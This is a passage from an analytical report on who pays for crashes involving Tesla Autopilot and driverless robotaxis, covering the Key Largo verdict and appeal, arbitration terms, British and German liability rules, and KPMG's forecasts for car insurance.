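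Tesla's best argument against any punitive award is *Tesla v. Banner*, which a Florida appeals court decided earlier in 2025. That case also involved a crash on Autopilot and complaints of missing geofencing, weak driver monitoring and poor warnings. The court refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages because Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal judges hearing a case under state law normally follow such rulings unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

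Before the trial, Judge Bloom distinguished the Key Largo case from *Banner*, writing that the *Banner* record appeared to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers, that other manufacturers had avoided them or that Tesla could have fixed them. Tesla replied that the *Banner* plaintiff had presented similar evidence. It also said that many of the differences between the cases had since disappeared, because the judge kept the NTSB's conclusions about an earlier crash from the jury and agreed that neither Tesla's marketing nor its handling of crash data could justify punitive damages.

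The crash data may still have influenced the jury. Tesla had denied having key data and video from the car until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered them. Tesla called this an honest mistake, and by its account the judge found no bad faith. But Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a Bloomberg podcast after the verdict that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla attached a transcript to its motion. Her impression supports Tesla's complaint that the jurors may have punished the company for something the judge had ruled irrelevant to punishment, though it does not prove what they were thinking.

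Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### The dispute over the cap

Tesla says that even if it loses on *Banner*, Florida law limits what it owes. A state statute caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant entitled thereto", and the parties disagree about which compensatory damages to multiply.

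- The plaintiffs count the full $129 million. Three times that is $387 million, so the $200 million award fits under the cap. Judge Bloom used this figure.
- Tesla counts only its own 33%. Three times $42.57 million is $127.71 million, which would bring its total to $170.28 million. News reports give $172 million because they round Tesla's share up to $43 million before multiplying.

Tesla told reporters that a pre-trial agreement with the plaintiffs also set the limit at three times its own share of the compensation. The plaintiffs say the agreement based the limit on the total compensation.

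Tesla argues that a claimant is "awarded" only what the final judgment orders the defendant to pay. It cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a tobacco case the Florida Supreme Court decided in 2023. The court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 the company owed after the reduction for fault, not the original $300,000. Tesla concedes that the court did not expressly decide how the statute works. It adds that under the plaintiffs' reading, a company only 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation and could owe $900,000 in punitive damages.

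That example is less absurd than Tesla suggests. Punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, and a company can behave very badly even if a reckless driver did more to cause the crash. *Coates* does favour Tesla, though. Tesla also argues on constitutional grounds that when compensation is already large, punitive damages should not exceed it.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla's total | As a share of the $129 million loss |
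|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.1 million | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | 33% |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | 0% |

These percentages come from one crash that ended in a plaintiffs' verdict. Tesla's incentives depend on its average payment per dollar of harm across all crashes, including those that led to a cheap settlement or no claim.

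The punitive award is the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal. Appeals courts generally defer to jurors on facts such as whether a design was defective, but they decide for themselves whether a punitive award is unconstitutionally large.

### What the outside briefs argue

Three outside briefs from July 9, 2026 support Tesla. The longest on liability is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which trade groups for insurers and online businesses also signed. The brief notes that the plaintiffs said Tesla's car needed geofencing, driver cameras and better emergency braking because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. The brief calls the result an "innovation tax", since a manufacturer could reduce its risk of being sued by leaving out driver assistance, which the Chamber thinks would lead to more deaths.

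The Chamber's argument applies claim D, that fear of liability will delay or stop the technology, to driver assistance. It also repeats Marchant and Lindor's worry that an expert can always find one more feature a car should have had. The argument depends on Autopilot making cars safer overall, but the brief supports this with NHTSA's general statement about what driver assistance could achieve, which is not evidence about Autopilot itself. A system that makes some drivers less attentive creates a risk that an ordinary car does not have, and it is reasonable to ask its maker to reduce that risk. The Chamber's argument about braking is stronger, because a car that stops for objects outside its lane may also stop for things that are not there and cause a rear-end crash.

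The Chamber also argues that no company has to warn people that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous. That is true, but McGee knew that distracted driving was risky. His mistake was thinking Autopilot would protect him from it, and the jury was entitled to decide whether Tesla had told him clearly enough that it would not.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law centre, addressed only the punitive award. It stressed that the plaintiffs tried the case entirely under strict liability, whereas punitive damages require extreme carelessness. This overlooks the judge's separate and much stricter jury instruction on gross negligence. The brief's other points, that Tesla followed industry standards and kept adding safeguards, are harder to answer under *Banner*.

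Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share, Electrek reported. Florida's legislators have also considered a bill to limit such suits.

The plaintiffs' case depends on the idea that a manufacturer should plan for foreseeable recklessness when its own product encourages it. They can argue this even if McGee was reckless, and Schreiber acknowledged at trial that McGee was negligent. Florida's test for design defects partly supports the idea, because it covers products that people use "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" as well as those they use as intended.

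### Settlements after the verdict

Miguel Custodio, a car-crash lawyer with no role in the case, said the verdict would "open the floodgates" and encourage more people to go to court. Tesla has mostly settled rather than go to trial. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving, its more advanced package that still requires a driver's supervision.

Tesla settled the Mendoza family's suit in September, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 miles per hour, hit a fire engine parked across a California freeway at the scene of an earlier accident. His brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was badly hurt. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected the family's claim that Tesla concealed the system's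 limits but allowed them to pursue a fraudulent misrepresentation claim based on the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 attributed the settlement to that ruling in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). That connection is hard to establish, because Tesla settled sixteen months after the ruling and had lost the Key Largo trial in between. The ruling only let the claim go forward, and no jury decided whether Musk's statements had misled Mendoza.

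According to the same report, claimants were demanding up to $14.5 billion in total from Tesla over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Demands are a poor guide to what a company will pay. The Riverside plaintiffs, for example, asked for $400 million and received nothing. But with demands this large, Tesla could save a lot by settling quietly if a few more juries agreed with the one in Miami.

### Buyers and investors

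Some Tesla customers sued over financial losses rather than injuries. They said the company had claimed since October 2016 that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, and that buyers had paid extra for software that did not work as promised. Each buyer's loss is too small to justify hiring experts for a separate trial, so the suit is practical only as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of thousands.

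In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco partly granted class certification in a case over Tesla's self-driving claims. Tesla buys no traditional advertising and reaches customers through its website, social media and Musk himself, according to the legal blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Lin concluded that thousands of buyers had probably seen the hardware claim on the website. She also noted that Tesla had not demonstrated a long-distance drive without a human in any of its cars, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

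The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out her order on October 16, 2026. The three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The ruling did not address whether Tesla's claims were false. The suit continues, but the buyers cannot sue together for now, and even one with a good case may find it too expensive to pursue alone.

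Investors also lost in December 2025, when the same court upheld the dismissal of their suit accusing Tesla and Musk of deceiving them about the technology's capabilities and safety record. Perera (2025) reported in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* that the investors had not identified any false statement they could legally sue over.

### How far liability moved

When a human was supervising the car, liability shifted slowly and only partly to the manufacturer. Juries assigned Tesla no fault in 2023 and a third of the fault in 2025. The 2025 verdict was Tesla's first loss before a jury in a fatal Autopilot case, and it came more than nine years after Joshua Brown's death and thirteen years after Marchant and Lindor's article. The Key Largo plaintiffs waited more than six years for a verdict, and the appeal was still undecided more than seven years after the crash.

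RAND's tentative forecast that blame would shift only as far as the car takes over the driving fits this record well. RAND was also right that carmakers would keep blaming drivers, and it foresaw lawsuits over drivers' attention like the Key Largo case. Marchant and Lindor's firmer forecast was about cars with no driver to blame, so the record does not contradict it.

The verdict against Tesla gave McGee's victims a second source of money without relieving him of much that he could have paid. After an ordinary crash, he would have owed all the damages, but they could have collected only what he and his insurer had. Saying that liability "moved" to the manufacturer is therefore slightly misleading. Where drivers are underinsured and injuries are severe, the manufacturer's liability mostly adds to the driver's.

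Claimants won by arguing that Tesla had designed every Autopilot car badly and had not warned drivers well enough. They had little success arguing that it had built a particular car wrongly. Villasenor expected misleading advertising to be grounds for lawsuits on its own, but so far it has supported them only weakly. One judge dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim in the Key Largo case, another let a fraud claim go forward in the Mendoza case, and the buyers and investors both lost on appeal. In Key Largo, marketing was more useful as part of the explanation for why the driver took his eyes off the road. A suit over advertising may fail because nobody can show which claims each customer read, which a jury does not need to know to decide that a car is badly designed.

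## Who paid when no human was driving?

*Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) called Tesla's defense in the Key Largo case a "blame the driver" strategy. A company cannot use that strategy when its car has no driver. The limited public evidence suggests that the company running the car pays, nearly always through a private settlement. This mostly supports claim A, that liability will move from drivers to manufacturers, although Marchant and Lindor expected carmakers to be the ones paying.

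### From the crash to the payment

Suppose a robotaxi turns across a cyclist's path and she breaks her wrist. The car stops and alerts the company's remote staff, who can speak to the passengers and call an ambulance. The company reports the claim to its insurer, or handles it directly if it pays small losses out of its own funds. To run driverless cars in California, a company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, using insurance, a bond or its own money. That is 200 times the $25,000 per injured person that many states require of ordinary drivers. Insurers did not write their standard liability policies for self-driving cars, and some now charge robotaxi fleets by the mile, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

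The cyclist's lawyer then demands that the company keep the evidence. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises other lawyers for crash victims to do this immediately and to ask for the car's sensor data and video, the logs of any help from remote staff, and the company's inspection and investigation reports. The company or its insurer looks at the same recordings. If the robotaxi was clearly at fault, the company offers money, and in return the cyclist signs a release that ends her claim and often requires her to keep the amount secret. If they cannot agree, she can sue.

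In *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's car project, predicted that the car's recordings would leave little doubt about who had broken the traffic rules, and that the company would then pay promptly because a trial would cost more. He also thought a company might deliberately take a minor property-damage case to trial to get a precedent without an injured person in front of the jury. No company is known to have done so.

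After a robotaxi crash, the company holds nearly all the recordings, which can settle an argument about fault only if both sides can see them. Templeton assumed that companies would have to give the recordings to the injured person. Cowan expects companies to resist, mainly by arguing that the data contain trade secrets.

### The first suits

The first known lawsuit over a self-driving car crash was *Nilsson v. General Motors*. In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in heavy San Francisco traffic behind a Chevrolet Bolt run by Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. The Bolt began to move into the left lane, then returned to its lane and knocked him down. Nilsson hurt his neck and shoulder and needed lengthy treatment, according to the BBC's *GM settles self-driving legal action with California biker*. He sued in January 2018, and by the end of May the two sides had told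 the court they were settling, Insurance Journal reported. The amount is not public.

The Bolt had a safety driver at the wheel (Jalopnik, *GM Settles Lawsuit With Motorcyclist Over Crash With Self-Driving Chevy Bolt*), and Nilsson's lawyers said the driver had "commanded" the lane change (Lemberg, 2018, *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car*). Even so, Nilsson sued GM for negligence and did not allege that the car was defective.

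Suing for negligence rather than a design defect could have saved him a lot of money. To prove a design defect, he would probably have needed experts to explain how GM could have written better lane-changing software. To prove negligence, he wanted to show only that the car had moved as no careful driver would. It is unclear whether that would work if nobody were in the driver's seat, because software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so a court would have to find that the company was careless. The case settled without a ruling on that question.

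Cowan recommends focusing on what the company's people did. They may have run the cars in unsafe conditions, supervised the remote staff badly or ignored earlier incidents, and a jury can find any of these careless even if the software worked as designed. He also recommends alleging a defect, though he considers it harder to prove. Design claims are somewhat easier in California than in most states because, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

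Jenifer Hanki's suit against Waymo and its parent, Alphabet, uses both approaches. Her lawyers filed the *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (Bay Area Bicycle Law, 2025) in San Francisco in June 2025. She says she was cycling in a marked bike lane that February when a passenger in a Waymo, which had stopped in a no-stopping zone, opened a rear door in front of her. She hit the door and was thrown against a second Waymo that was moving into the bike lane. She blames where the first car stopped and Waymo's "Safe Exit" feature, which is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists. According to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*, she had not proved these allegations in court as of October 2026.

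Hanki also accuses Waymo of intentional battery, arguing that the company was practically certain its passengers would hit cyclists with car doors. This is the weakest part of her case, because any large taxi firm can be practically certain that somebody will eventually get hurt, and courts do not usually treat that as an intention to hurt a particular person. Her negligence and defect claims are more conventional, and McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching note about a different crash, lists the same two as the likely grounds for a claim.

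A passenger played a part in Hanki's crash by opening the door. Waymo's October 2023 rider terms (Waymo, 2023) require account holders to cover the company's losses from their own or a guest's carelessness. If similar terms applied in 2025, Waymo could try to recover part of any payment from the person who booked the ride.

Cruise made the largest known payment over a driverless crash. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her. Bloomberg reported a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million, according to Baller Alert. The human driver had fled, so Cruise was the obvious source of compensation.

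When a company shares the blame for a crash, state law can greatly increase what it pays. In California, any defendant who shares the blame can owe all of the victim's financial losses, such as medical bills, but owes only its own percentage of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a victim is awarded $5 million for each, and the jury puts 80% of the fault on a driver who has vanished and 20% on the robotaxi company. The company would owe $6 million. In Florida, it would owe only 20% of the total, or $2 million, just as Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share in the Key Largo case.

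No verdict over a driverless car's crash had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The strongest form of Claim A, which concerns cars with nobody inside to blame, therefore rests on a few settlements and pending suits. These are consistent with what Marchant and Lindor expected, but no jury has yet had to decide what makes a driverless car's driving unreasonable.

### What riders sign

Most riders have given up their right to a jury before they get in, because robotaxi companies require arbitration, a private hearing in which a paid arbitrator decides the case and the loser can rarely appeal. Waymo's 2023 terms require riders to arbitrate almost every dispute individually and confidentially. Riders can opt out by email within 30 days of first accepting the terms, or take small claims to small-claims court. The terms still required arbitration of injury claims when Cowan opened an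 account in March 2026.

Under the 2023 terms, a rider who starts an arbitration case pays at most $250 in filing fees, Waymo pays the arbitrator, and the arbitrator can award whatever a court could. The terms limit most claims to the price of the ride, so a rider who misses a flight might get only the fare back, but this limit does not apply to injuries caused by Waymo's negligence or by a defect. That comes close to the 2015 promise by Google, where Waymo began, to pay if its technology was at fault. But in arbitration, other victims, insurers and regulators may never learn why the company paid.

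California's appeal court strengthened these arbitration agreements in July 2026, in *Wilkins v. Cruise*. Gino Wilkins worked for Cruise but was riding as a customer when he was hurt. He sued Cruise and two GM companies for negligence and product defects, and the trial judge let him stay in court. The appeal judges sent him to arbitration, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026). The terms filled about 31 phone screens, with the arbitration section starting on the twelfth, but the sign-up screen stated clearly that continuing meant agreeing to them. The GM companies could also use the agreement, although they had not signed it.

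A pedestrian, cyclist or driver without a Waymo account can sue in court. Cowan says people outside the car are free of the terms only if they have no account. It is unsettled whether a company could force a pedestrian into arbitration because she once downloaded its app, and the question will matter more as more people download these apps. A guest on somebody else's ride might also have to arbitrate, which Cowan thinks could depend on whether the guest knew about the terms, rode often or was a child.

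Other operators have similar rules. Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* cover accidents that injure or kill the user "or anyone else" in connection with the service. Motional, whose robotaxis customers book through Uber, incorporates Uber's arbitration agreement into its own terms, and Avride's *Terms of Service* (2025) also rule out class actions. In late 2017, *Waymo goes totally unmanned, arbitration and other news*, a post on Templeton's blog, Brad Ideas, discussed whether a bill in Congress would let fleets require passengers to waive their right to sue. None of the eight claims took such waivers into account.

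Arbitration matters for claim B, that existing tort law will cope without broad new statutes, because Villasenor's confidence rested on courts working out answers case by case. Arbitrators can apply the same law and reach the same result, but their decisions are confidential, so later courts cannot rely on them for guidance.

### One company in place of several

Marchant and Lindor expected an injured person to have several companies to sue. If customers had owned the cars, as Volvo assumed, the owner and their insurer would have been involved too. A crash could then have led to arguments over whether the owner had cleaned the sensors, installed the latest software or used the system in the wrong weather.

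Robotaxi fleets made most of those arguments unnecessary. Waymo designs the driving system, runs the cars, and decides when to update them and where they may go. It is also the licensed carrier, and in that role it told California's transport regulator in January 2026 that it was giving more than 450,000 paid driverless rides a week. Hanki alleges that it holds the required insurance as well. Waymo would pay as the maker if a jury blamed the software, or as the operator if it blamed fleet management. A claimant would sue Waymo in either case, though what she had to prove would differ.

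Carmakers are now rarely sued over driverless crashes. Hanki did not sue Jaguar, although her crash involved two of its cars. California law supports that choice because it treats a company that adds self-driving equipment to a vehicle built by another company as the manufacturer of the autonomous technology. Claim A therefore holds for driverless cars only if "manufacturer" means the company that built the driving system.

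*Preventing a collision with the future* (Hindin, 2022) surveyed lawyers' more exotic proposals, which included treating a self-driving car as its owner's chauffeur, as a taxi driver working for the manufacturer, or even as a dog whose owner pays for its bites. The taxi comparison turned out to be the useful one because the cars are used as taxis. Smith had foreseen that companies might sell rides, but most of the liability debate was about cars that people would buy.

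The arrangement is becoming more complicated again. In Austin and Atlanta, people book Waymo cars through Uber, and in several cities other firms charge, clean and maintain the fleet. If a worn tyre caused a crash, the maintenance firm could share the blame. The victim can still claim against Waymo first, and large companies normally agree in advance how to divide such costs.

### Who counts as the operator?

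Traffic law assumes each car has a driver, so states had to decide whom to hold responsible when a driverless car runs a red light.

- California defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Hindin argued that this arguably meant the manufacturer or software designer, but it could also describe a passenger who taps a button to start the ride.
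- Texas avoided that ambiguity in a 2017 statute. When the system is driving, its owner counts as the operator, wherever that owner happens to be, but "solely" for the purpose of enforcing traffic law.
- Arizona's governor ordered in 2018 that police could cite the person testing or operating a driverless car, and the legislature put the state's main rules for these cars into statute in 2021.

California's definition left police in San Bruno with nobody to ticket in September 2025, when they stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. Since July 1, 2026, a law, AB 1777, has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer instead. The notice records an officer's opinion and the manufacturer can dispute it, so *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles* (Sweat, 2026), written for people considering a claim, goes too far in describing it as official evidence of fault. The notice may still help a claimant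 find out what happened.

These rules mostly determine who is responsible for a traffic offence. To recover damages for an injury, a claimant in any of the three states still has to prove negligence or a defect. But breaking a traffic law is often good evidence of negligence, so when the law clearly identifies the operator, the claimant has a more direct claim against the company.

### What became of the carmakers' pledges

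Claim E, that manufacturers will accept liability themselves, came mainly from Volvo, Google and Mercedes-Benz. Volvo never had to keep its promise in the ten years after making it, because it sold no car that the promise covered. At the end of 2017 it scaled its Gothenburg project back to cars that customers had to supervise and postponed the self-driving version to about 2021. In 2022 it announced Ride Pilot, an unsupervised motorway system for a new electric SUV. The SUV went on sale without Ride Pilot, and in 2025 Volvo dropped the laser sensor that the system was to use.

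Mercedes's level 3 system, Drive Pilot, reached German customers in May 2022 and later became available in California and Nevada. The driver could look away, but only on certain motorways, in good conditions and in slow traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 kilometres per hour, and Mercedes later raised it to 95 in Germany. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes while the system was driving, as long as drivers met their own obligations, including taking over within ten seconds of a request.

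No publicly known claim tested that promise. Few customers bought Drive Pilot, and Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class it presented in January 2026, choosing instead to develop a system that the driver has to supervise. With that system, Mercedes can again argue that the driver should have been watching.

Google's promise was the least dramatic of the three and lasted the longest. Waymo runs its own cars, so it would face most of these liability claims even without a promise. Claim E came true where a company had little choice about being responsible, but it has hardly mattered where customers owned the car.

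### Paying first and arguing later

In Britain and Germany, unlike in the United States, a crash victim can collect without proving carelessness or a defect, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The policy also protects the person in the driver's seat, who could not claim under ordinary liability cover if nobody else was at fault. Compensation falls if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer can refuse to pay an owner who altered the software without permission or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

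Germany could apply an existing principle to self-driving cars. Its Road Traffic Act already made a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, except in extreme outside events. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. When Germany legalised conditional self-driving in 2017, it doubled the limit on strict liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident caused by the automated system. A 2021 law extended these rules to driverless vehicles.

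| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim first? | The car's insurer | The keeper, through the car's insurer |
| What must the victim show? | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation |
| Can the person in the driver's seat claim? | Usually | Not under the keeper's strict liability |
| Who can pursue the manufacturer? | The insurer | The keeper or the insurer |

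The German rule is easier for a bystander to use because it applies whether a human or a computer was driving. A victim in Britain has to show that the car was driving itself, which may require data from the car. The British rule is better for the person in the driver's seat, whom German law still treats as the driver of a level 3 car.

Neither rule has been seriously tested on self-driving cars. The British government had put no models on the list of cars covered by the 2018 Act when Parliament replaced the list with an authorisation system in 2024. German courts apply the keeper's liability to ordinary crashes every day, but they are not known to have ruled on a crash in which a car was legally driving itself. In September 2026, the Slovenian article *Ko se zaleti avto brez voznika* (Avto-magazin, 2026) still described driverless crashes as something European insurers would soon have to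 deal with in practice.

Both systems should compensate victims more quickly than an American products liability suit. Whether they also make manufacturers careful depends on how often insurers then sue manufacturers to recover what they paid. An insurer that has paid €8,000 for a broken wrist and would need €30,000 of expert evidence to prove a software defect will probably not sue, and will spread the loss across its customers' premiums instead. It has a better reason to sue if the same defect has caused fifty such claims, because the same evidence could help it recover €400,000.

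## Did car insurance shrink?

Personal auto insurance has grown since 2015, when KPMG forecast that it could shrink by about 60% by 2040. Insurers earned $369.6 billion in premiums from it in 2025, about 85% more than in 2015 and over a third more after inflation. The forecast is the main source of claim F (that personal auto insurance will shrink sharply), and it could still come true. But KPMG also published its assumptions and dates for intermediate steps, and several of those dates have passed.

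### How KPMG reached 60%

KPMG's *Marketplace of change* (2015) starts its calculation with how often vehicles crash. KPMG expected accidents per vehicle to fall by 80% between 2013 and 2040, to 0.009 a year, or about one every 110 years. Driver assistance would bring the first reductions. The steep fall would start around 2025, when driverless cars became widely available and began to replace existing cars.

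KPMG expected each remaining accident to cost more because self-driving cars would carry expensive sensors and computers. Nyce, Schneider and Loughin (2015), in the slide presentation *Automobile Insurance in the Era of Autonomous Vehicles*, put the average cost of an accident at $13,600 in 2013 and $34,900 in 2040. With one-fifth as many accidents per vehicle, each costing about 2.6 times as much, the loss per vehicle would fall by roughly half. KPMG forecast a smaller drop in total losses, from about $145 billion to $85 billion, which suggests that it also expected 10% to 15% more vehicles.

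KPMG then divided the smaller total among different kinds of insurance. Commercial policies would cover more of the losses as people switched from their own cars to shared fleets, and products liability policies would cover crashes caused by the technology.

| Type of insurance | Losses in 2013 | Losses in 2040 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal auto | $126 billion (87%) | $49 billion (58%) | down 61% |
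| Commercial auto | $19 billion (13%) | $24 billion (28%) | up 26% |
| Products liability | about zero | $12 billion (14%) | new |
| Total | $145 billion | $85 billion | down 41% |

KPMG rounded the fall in personal auto losses to 60%. Safer cars account for about two-thirds of the fall, since losses would still have dropped to $74 billion if personal auto had kept its 87% share. The remaining $25 billion comes from losses moving to fleets and manufacturers, so claim F depends partly on claim A, that liability will move from drivers to manufacturers.

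The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation, KPMG actuary Chris Nyce told Claims Journal in 2015. He added that premiums would fall nearly in proportion to losses and that the drop might be even greater in real terms. Because the amounts include inflation, the assumed rise in repair costs is less dramatic than it looks. Going from $13,600 to $34,900 in 27 years takes an increase of 3.6% a year, and ordinary inflation would account for more than half of that.

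The assumption about crashes matters far more. If each accident cost 2.6 times as much, accidents per vehicle would have to fall by 61% to keep losses per vehicle the same. If they fell by 10%, losses per vehicle would more than double. New sensors also make a car more expensive to repair from the day it is sold, but crashes become rare only after safer cars have replaced most of the old ones. Insurers could therefore expect costs to rise for years before they fell, even if KPMG was right about 2040. KPMG did not forecast such a rise, and the scale on its chart of total losses stops at 100% of the 2013 figure.

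KPMG hedged its forecast, writing that the sector "could" shrink and that nobody could be sure of the future. But it called the decline its baseline scenario and described its method as "a middle-ground approach".

### The dates along the way

KPMG forecast four phases. Cars that did part of the driving would arrive in 2017, and fully autonomous cars would become more common from about 2020. Compulsory car-to-car radios would be in new vehicles by about 2022, and KPMG thought they might be the tipping point for self-driving. From 2025, all new vehicles would be able to drive themselves, and owners might have older ones retrofitted.

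The white paper also opens with a story set in 2030 about the president of the fictional GoGo Auto Insurance. In the story, crashes have fallen by more than half in 15 years, personal auto insurance is about two-thirds of its 2015 size, and nearly half of all auto insurers have disappeared.

KPMG forecast the first phase slightly too late, since Tesla released Autopilot in the same month as the white paper, and the last phase far too early. In 2025 no carmaker sold Americans a car that could drive itself anywhere. The closest was Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which worked only on certain motorways in slow traffic. Even in late 2026, robotaxis made up only about one vehicle in 70,000.

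The 2025 date mattered most because the steep fall in crashes that KPMG forecast depended on it. But even if every new car had been self-driving from 2025, Americans would have had to replace or convert nearly all their vehicles within 15 years to meet the forecast's 2040 date. Earlier safety features had taken about twice as long, as RAND noted in 2014, so KPMG had to assume large-scale retrofits or much faster replacement.

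### The bolder forecast of 2017

KPMG raised its forecast two years later in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology Could Shrink Auto Insurance Sector By 71 Percent* (2017), which extended the model to 2050 and predicted 90% fewer accidents per vehicle. KPMG also expected most travel in cities and their suburbs to be on demand by 2024, but most Americans there still drive their own cars.

The 71% and the earlier 60% measure different things. The 71% covers personal auto, commercial auto and products liability together (Carrier Management, 2017), so the matching figure from 2015 is the 41% fall in the total. Slides by Gunder reproduce the breakdown, in which losses fall from about $192 billion in 2017 to $55 billion in 2050 and personal auto's share drops from 86% to 22%. Personal auto losses therefore fall by 93%, from about $165 billion to $12 billion. The slides label this the "Perfect Storm" scenario,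 a qualification that the press release left out.

KPMG's starting figure had also risen by about a third, from $145 billion for 2013 to $192 billion for 2017. Some of the difference may come from how KPMG counted losses. Still, the 2015 model projected that total losses would fall from the start, and KPMG responded to the higher total by announcing that change had accelerated.

### Premiums and losses since 2015

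American insurers wrote $199.6 billion of personal auto premiums in 2015, nearly $246 billion in 2018 and $359 billion in 2024. The first two totals come from PropertyCasualty360's *Top 10 personal auto carriers for 2015, as ranked by NAIC* (2016) and *Top 15 private passenger auto carriers in 2018 ranked by NAIC* (2019), and the third comes from Autobody News' *Top U.S. Auto Insurers Expand Market Share in 2024, Led by Progressive*. (NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of state insurance regulators.)

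The 2025 figure of $369.6 billion, from CollisionWeek's *Progressive Closes Gap with State Farm* (2026), counts earned premiums, the part of each premium that covers time already elapsed. Earned premiums lag behind written premiums when prices are rising, so comparing this figure with written premiums from 2015 slightly understates the growth. The consumer price index rose about 36% between 2015 and 2025, so the 2015 total is worth about $271 billion in 2025 dollars.

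Losses are a better test than premiums, because premiums could rise while losses fell if insurers were charging more. In 2025, insurers' losses were 68.1% of premiums for personal auto liability and 52.6% for physical damage, which covers the customer's own car, according to NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026). Total personal auto losses must therefore have been between $194 billion and $252 billion. Even the low end of that range is higher than KPMG's starting figure for 2013, which was about $125 billion, or roughly $173 billion in 2025 dollars.

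KPMG's forecast of less than $50 billion in 2040 is still possible, but losses would now have to fall by 74% to 80% in 15 years. Without adjusting for inflation, that is a drop of 9% or 10% every year, starting immediately.

KPMG was right that premiums follow losses. Losses jumped in 2022, and CollisionWeek reports that earned premiums then rose by 12.3% in 2023 and 14.1% in 2024. When physical damage losses fell by 8% in 2025, growth in written premiums for that cover slowed to 1.2%. Self-driving cars are unlikely to have caused the fall, because there were so few. Physical damage cover also pays for storm damage, and no hurricane made landfall in the United States that year. Liability losses, which depend more directly on crashes, kept rising.

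### Fewer claims, bigger bills

Crashes were already increasing when KPMG published its model. The Insurance Information Institute (2016), an industry body, found that collision claims became 2.6% more frequent between 2014 and 2016, while their average cost rose by 8.2%. By 2016 accidents were as frequent as before the 2008 recession, according to Verisk's *Auto frequency severity woes persist*. Americans had driven less during the recession, so part of the increase was probably a return to normal. KPMG's base year, 2013, may have made the underlying trend look better than it was.

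The Insurance Research Council found that claims became less frequent over 20 years, while the cost per claim rose and then surged after the pandemic began in 2020. Verisk's *2024 Executive Insights* (2024) shows the same pattern, though its figures for the latest year are preliminary.

| Type of cover | Claims per 100 insured cars, five-year average | Latest year, to March 2024 | Cost per claim, five-year average | Latest year |
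|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to other people | 0.8 | 0.7 | $21,918 | $25,118 |
| Damage to other people's property | 2.7 | 2.6 | $4,694 | $5,844 |
| Collision damage to own car | 4.7 | 4.5 | $5,329 | $7,155 |
| Theft, hail and similar | 6.4 | 6.4 | $1,697 | $2,191 |

The five-year average includes the 2020 lockdowns, when people drove little, so comparing against it probably understates the fall in claims. Even so, claim frequency has barely fallen compared with the 80% drop KPMG expected by 2040, and a collision claim cost about a third more than the five-year average.

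The last row is a reason to doubt that personal auto insurance will disappear, because a car that never crashes can still be stolen or damaged by hail. Multiplying frequency by cost gives an annual loss of about $790 for a car with all four kinds of cover, of which theft, hail and similar events account for about $140.

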